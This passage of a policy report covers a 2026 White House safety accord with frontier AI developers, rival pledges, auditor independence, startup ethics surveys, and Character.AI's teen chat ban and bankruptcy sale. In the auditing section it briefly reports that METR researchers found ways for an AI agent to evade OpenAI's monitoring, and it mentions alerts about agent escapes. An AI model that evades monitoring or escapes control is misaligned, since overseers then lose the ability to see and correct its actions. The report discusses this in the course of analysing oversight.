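The companies had good reason to sign whether or not they cared about safety, because a public agreement with the president could help them head off regulation. Senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, and three states had already passed laws on frontier developers. The companies could cite the agreement when legislators asked what they were doing about safety.

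The accord's text complicates this explanation a little because, Mascellino reports, it allows for the measures to become laws or regulations eventually. Companies that wanted no law would probably have preferred to leave that out, while those that expected one would have liked it because they were writing a first draft of the rules.

The accord also required little that the companies weren't already doing or about to do. Anthropic had already announced that it would host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, so the accord mainly means that their first audit comes sooner.

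The executives described the accord differently. Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", a view that suits the commercial interests of his company, which sells chips to all the competing developers. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Amodei, who had asked for limits on the rate of progress less than three weeks earlier, said that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion" and that everyone needed to work together to "win safely". The accord included a version of his proposal for outside evaluators, but nothing on pacing. He may have signed because he thought a weak common standard was better than none, or because refusing a second request from this administration would have been damaging.

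### Is a weak accord better than none?

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered. Londoño was more critical of an earlier testing framework, which was voluntary and unpublished, saying it wouldn't reassure anyone (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*). The accord is at least public, so outsiders can compare what the companies promised with what they do.

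The best argument for the accord is that the realistic alternative in September was no federal agreement. The president opposed a law, Congress was deadlocked, and the accidents were already happening. A voluntary standard can also be revised within weeks, as this one was when dates were added, whereas a bad statute can stay in force for decades.

The accord probably matters most for the companies that had been doing least. Anthropic was already running a safety framework and had METR in its offices before the December deadlines appeared. xAI and Meta had both scored badly in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. If the accord makes those two hire competent auditors and listen to them, it will have done something the race to the top did not. It would also slightly weaken the argument that a careful company can't adopt safeguards because its rivals have none.

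Critics doubt that the standard will be high enough to do this. Before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest (Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates don't resolve this, because they fix when a company must have standards, not what the standards must contain. Companies also decide what their safety frameworks contain, and they have used that freedom to loosen them.

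Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, goes further. According to Duball, he says that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm that unsafe decisions do to Americans. The accord does nothing about liability and doesn't slow the race. Pascal's claim is probably too absolute, though, since better monitoring would reduce some risks even if a company adopted it for bad reasons.

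The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a position between these, arguing that the accord can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it. The history of the nuclear and chemical industries supports this. The accord has outside checks, which the chemical industry's programme lacked at first. But unlike the nuclear operators' inspections, it has no strong regulator behind it, and the president who announced it has told the companies to police themselves.

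The critics are right that the accord is not enough, but that doesn't make it harmful. It would be harmful if it took the place of a better law, but there is little sign of that so far, because the House leadership seemed unlikely to pass one anyway and the state laws remain in force. The risk will grow if Congress nears agreement on a bill and the companies argue that the accord has made the bill unnecessary.

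### Who audits the auditors?

The accord depends heavily on the outside auditor, the only one of the four layers that doesn't belong to the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and the article's headline calls the gap a "giant loophole" in the deal. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work. But she is right that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor.

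One problem is that the accord accepts either an audit or an evaluation, so a company that wants to avoid difficult findings can choose an audit. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, for example whether OpenAI has a monitoring policy, somebody reviews the alerts and the records are complete. An evaluator tries to defeat the monitoring. METR's researchers found ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring because they looked for them, and a review of the paperwork could easily have missed those gaps.

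Another problem is that the company chooses its own auditor. Even if every auditor is honest, a company with weak controls may find one that will pass it by sounding out several before it hires one. If each of three audit firms independently has a 70% chance of failing the company, the chance that all three would fail it is only about 34%, so the company has about a 66% chance of finding a firm that will pass it.

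There is good experimental evidence that it matters who picks and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, which often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories then polluted less. The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. But under the accord, the six companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

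American accounting had a similar problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, and barred those firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no such board. The signers could voluntarily copy some of the accounting rules, for example by publishing what they pay their auditors and having their board committee, rather than the chief executive, choose the auditors.

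California may provide the first real rules, but its register of AI auditors may not exist until 2029, about two years after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. That seems especially likely for auditors, since a firm that has met California's criteria will want to advertise this elsewhere.

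### Paris, Dumfries House and a standards body

The accord soon faced competing pledges. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

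The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted them. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, there are ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, and the signers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

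Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed something different, an industry body that would set standards.

| Initiative | Companies behind it | Main content | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None, apart from political pressure |
| Paris Call | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared incident alerts | None of its own, though the governments that signed can pass laws |
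| Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others | Ten principles for responsible development | None, since a conference charity can't penalise anyone |
| Standards body | Proposed by Hassabis | Common industry standards | Whatever its members agree to give it |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three pledges in under ten weeks, which suggests that signing one is very easy. The White House accord is the most demanding of the three because it has dates and specifies what a company must set up. However, it lacks the Paris Call's useful provision for shared alerts. An alert about an escape would let other developers check whether their agents could escape in the same way, whereas under the accord, reports of a problem go to the company's own board.

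A standards body could be stronger than any of these pledges, but only if companies gave it powers they have so far kept for themselves. It would need to inspect its members, publish its findings and expel those that fell short. Expulsion would have to harm a developer's business, which could happen if large customers or insurers refused to deal with non-members. The accord's signers could start from their existing agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They would also need to keep their standards from becoming an agreement to restrict competition, which is easier for a rule about monitoring than for a rule about when to release a model.

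## Safeguards at startups

Most companies that sell AI products are far smaller than the six that signed the White House accord and have no full-time safety staff. Their products also carry different dangers, because few of these companies train models close to the frontier.

According to *Startups and AI policy*, by Engine, a group that speaks for startups in policy debates, building a model from scratch is so expensive that many startups use open-source models or those of established firms. Startups that train their own usually do it for one narrow purpose. UnaliWear, for example, makes a watch whose model can tell a fall from someone flopping into a chair. A missed fall could kill the wearer, but the model doesn't need to be tested for whether it can help someone make biological weapons.

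A startup that builds on another firm's chatbot saves a great deal of work by relying on the supplier's tests and filters. But the supplier tested the general model, not the startup's product. A chatbot that answers ordinary questions carefully may be much less careful when a startup tells it to act as a therapist.

Startups also have less time. Suppose a ten-person company has $1.5 million in the bank and spends $125,000 a month more than it earns. It has a year to win customers or raise more money, so a two-month delay for testing uses a sixth of that time. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining never threatened its survival. A startup may also depend on a handful of customers and investors, any of whom can demand a safeguard or push for an early launch. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an interview study of the financial, regulatory and social pressures on AI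 startups, argues that these firms can adopt only a limited range of ethical practices.

### Principles and what startups gave up for them

The most detailed figures on startups predate ChatGPT. They come from *Ethical AI development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), which surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021. The survey went to 3,790 firms, found through the business database Crunchbase and two other lists, and 225 (about 6%) replied. The firms had 36 employees on average, but almost half had ten or fewer. The questions were about ethics principles, which at the time mostly concerned biased results and the misuse of personal data.

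A follow-up study, *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), reported on 376 startups, with a response rate of 8%. The table compares the two studies, with the 160 firms that Bessen and colleagues analysed in the first column.

| What the startup had done | Bessen and colleagues (2021 survey) | Impink (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted ethics principles | 58% | 59% |
| Turned down business because of them | 23% | Not reported |
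| Dropped training data because of them | 21% | Not reported |
| Dismissed an employee because of them | 7% | Not reported |
| Hired a minority or female programmer | 69% | 62% |
| Considered diversity when choosing data | 46% | 45% |
| Sought expert advice | 35% | 36% |
| Trained staff about unconscious bias | 27% | 24% |

The three costly actions were more common than they look, because only firms with principles could have acted on them. Of the 93 firms that had principles, 37 (40%) had turned down business, 33 (35%) had dropped data and 10 (11%) had dismissed somebody. More than half had done at least one of the three. This is a respectable record for companies with so little money to spare, though Bessen and colleagues warn that some of these events might have happened without the principles. The hiring figure is weaker evidence, since a firm can hire a woman without an ethics policy.

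The low response rate is a bigger problem. Executives who care about ethics are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If firms with principles were twice as likely to reply as firms without them, the true share with principles in 2021 would have been about 41%, not 58%.

After adjusting for size and location, Bessen and colleagues also found that startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have adopted principles. Startups that had dealt with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. Both groups were more likely to have dropped training data over their principles, and those that shared data with a large technology company were 23 points more likely to have turned down business.

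The large companies may have demanded principles from their partners, or taught them why principles were useful. Bessen and colleagues say they can't rule out that the large companies preferred partners that already had principles. The GDPR result is easier to explain, because a firm that has already hired somebody to handle privacy law can have that person write an ethics policy.

The evidence on investors is inconsistent. Bessen and colleagues write in their abstract that startups with earlier funding from institutional investors were more likely to have principles. In their main comparison, though, these startups were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them, and the positive result appears only for a combination of two funding measures. Impink found that having a policy made no difference to later funding, while costly actions such as dropping data or turning down business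 were associated with more funding. Investors may have rewarded those actions, or they may already have favored the startups that could afford them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) covers 414 people in 43 countries, from managers to security specialists, but they didn't all work at startups. Their familiarity with ethics principles and government initiatives varied a good deal by role and region. The paper can't show whether more startups have principles now than in 2021, or whether startups still turn down customers over them. Whether a startup drops training data is probably a less important test now, because a startup that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't choose the data used to train it.

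### Who asks for safeguards

Many of a startup's safeguards begin with somebody else's demand. The table lists common ones and what a startup risks by refusing.

| Safeguard | Who usually asks | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how people may use the product | The model's supplier | Access to the model |
| Answers to a security questionnaire | Business customers | The sale |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Business customers | Some sales, or a slower sale |
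| Checks on data rights and legal risks | Investors | The investment |
| Published ethics principles | Often nobody | Very little |

Suppliers have the most power. To use a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, a startup must accept a usage policy and apply it to its own customers. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required businesses to have a qualified professional review legal or medical advice produced with Claude before it reached consumers. Suppliers have their own interest in such rules because, as Impink points out, a startup's misbehaving product can also harm the larger firm behind it. Suppliers can monitor requests and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Startups are also subject to a supplier's decisions about its own models. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, any startup that had built a product on it lost access to it for 19 days.

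Before they buy, business customers such as hospitals and banks may send a startup a long questionnaire about who can see their data, whether the startup trains models on it, and what happens after a breach. A startup with five equally large customers would lose a fifth of its revenue if one of them left over a wrong answer. But a hospital is much more likely to ask about its patients' records than about whether the product could harm strangers.

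Certification lets a startup answer many such questions at once. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must set a policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, make somebody responsible, and check and correct its own work. An outside certifier then audits these procedures. A certificate lasts three years, and the certifier normally returns every year during that time.

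The standard doesn't say how safe a product has to be. Suppose a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose in 2% of its answers. The company that makes it could still be certified if it had measured and recorded the errors and followed its own procedure for deciding that the risk was acceptable. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody at the company is paying attention to risk, which can't be assumed at a firm of ten people.

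Investors can ask for safeguards before they invest. They may want proof that a startup has the right to use its data, or make it fix a legal problem. Bessen and colleagues suggest that investors worry about bad publicity and about being unable to sell the company later. An investor who wants fast growth may just as easily discourage safeguards.

No law requires these measures, but some are voluntary only in name because the startup could not refuse them and stay in business. If only one supplier has a model good enough for the startup's product, that supplier's rules bind it about as tightly as a law would. A startup that can choose among three suppliers with equally good models can look for the loosest rules, and one that can run an open-weight model itself has no supplier that can monitor its use or switch the model off. A certificate that one customer in ten requests is still optional,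 but it may not be for a startup that sells only to banks.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI sold entertainment to the public through an app where anyone could create a chatbot with a personality and talk to it for hours. It had no customers like banks or hospitals to scrutinize it. It was unusually prominent for a startup: investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*), and it had about 20 million users by October 2025. The pressure on it came from grieving families, and then from officials.

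Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His family sued that October. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that the company introduced changes meant to block sexual conversations with minors on the same day. A Texas lawsuit followed in December, and several states opened investigations. More parents sued in federal court in September 2025, about six weeks before the company changed its policy, according to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025). In October, California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, and on October 28 two senators said they would introduce a bill to ban such chatbots for minors.

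The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until it reached zero on 25 November. To find minors who had lied about their age, it planned to analyse users' behaviour and use an outside verification service, with facial recognition and identity documents as a last resort. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the age checks raised doubts.

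Teenagers could still use Character.AI's app to make videos and stories. On 25 November the company launched "Stories", a form of interactive fiction with its characters, as an alternative to chat (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). It also promised to fund a non-profit laboratory for safety research on AI entertainment.

The company openly acknowledged outside pressure in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), mentioning news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave more personal reasons in a TechCrunch interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He said he had a six-year-old and wanted her to grow up with safe AI, and hoped that "us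 leading the way sets a standard in the industry".

Lawsuits and the threat of regulation explain the timing best. The company had made its earlier change on the day a family sued, and it announced the ban a day after the senators announced their bill. But Anand, who had become chief executive only that June, deserves some credit, because no federal law required the ban and the bill might never have passed. He also expected to lose users, some of them to rivals such as OpenAI that still let teenagers chat. He told TechCrunch that earlier safeguards, including reports for parents and limits on romantic conversations, had driven away much of the app's under-18 audience.

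### What the ban cost

SiliconANGLE reported that the ban would affect about 10% of users. Its effect on revenue is harder to find, but some figures emerged from the company's later bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who had replaced Anand as chief executive. In August 2026, nine months after the ban took effect, the company took in $5.3 million from subscriptions and advertising. Monthly advertising revenue had grown from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million. The ban didn't stop revenue from growing, though it may have slowed the growth.

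Adams put the number of monthly users at about 12 million, below the earlier figure of 20 million. The two figures may count different things, and Adams doesn't say whether the lower one dates from before or after the ban. Even if the fall was real and every minor left, minors would account for only about two million of the eight million lost users. Some adults may also have left because they disliked the age checks.

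The ban may even have saved money. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its monthly costs were about $14 million. Computing made up 45% of those costs, or about $6 million, which was more than the company's entire revenue. If minors were 10% of users and each brought in as much revenue and used as much computing as an adult, losing them all would have reduced revenue by about $600,000 a month and computing costs by about $700,000. This estimate is rough, because teenagers may have chatted for longer or paid less than adults, but it suggests that losing two million users hurt the company's finances less than such a loss normally would.

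The ban had little to do with the company's collapse either. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler reports that, by the company's own account, legal costs contributed but the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The ban also came too late to remove the legal threat. The company settled several families' lawsuits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), but Kentucky sued it that January, and Pennsylvania's medical board took it to court in May.

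### A safeguard up for sale

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The risk of such a reversal is much greater at startups than at large developers, because startups often fail or change hands.

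The states wanted any buyer to meet nine conditions, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors, and limits on training models with people's chats (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The company's draft contract for bidders left out all nine (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale.

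On 2 December Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would buy the app for over $32 million. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's technology. The announcement included one specific protection, that no account belonging to a user under 18 would pass to the buyer. It also described Smirks and Pangs as committed to "high safety and privacy standards", which is too vague to check. Character.AI did not say whether the buyer must keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors who join later. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

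Even the specific protection depends on knowing who is under 18. The states count 2.1 million American accounts whose owners said they were minors, and think many other children may have registered as adults. If a million children had done so and the age checks caught 80% of them, the buyer would still receive 200,000 children's accounts and their private conversations.

### Which motives matter to a small firm

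Most startups have little reason to adopt safeguards out of fear of a global catastrophe, the motive Anthropic's leaders often cite, because their products couldn't cause one. Regulatory capture is also an unlikely motive for a firm that would struggle to pay for compliance itself. Demands from suppliers and customers matter much more to startups than to large developers, which can survive losing one customer. This pressure is most effective on startups that sell to cautious businesses. Consumer app users mostly want fewer restrictions, as Character.AI found when its teenage users left.

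Startups can fear lawsuits more than large companies do, since a single case could put them out of business. But victims may have little to collect. The two winning bids for Character.AI's assets total a little over $52 million, which isn't much to divide among creditors and anyone with a claim for serious harm. This may be partly why the Texas family also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders.

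There is very little evidence on whether safeguards delay startups' launches. Bessen and colleagues thought that dropping data or dismissing programmers could delay a launch, and that a young firm's survival often depends on reaching the market quickly, but they did not measure any delays. Getting a certificate is more likely to delay a sale to a large customer than the launch, because the startup can sell to less demanding customers in the meantime. Character.AI's ban did not delay anything, since the company was removing an existing feature. It did so within 27 days, and had been working on replacements for almost seven months.

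Some startups probably lose more time to their suppliers' safeguards than to their own. A company that has designed a product around the next Claude model can't launch it while Anthropic's pause on general releases lasts, however safe the product is.
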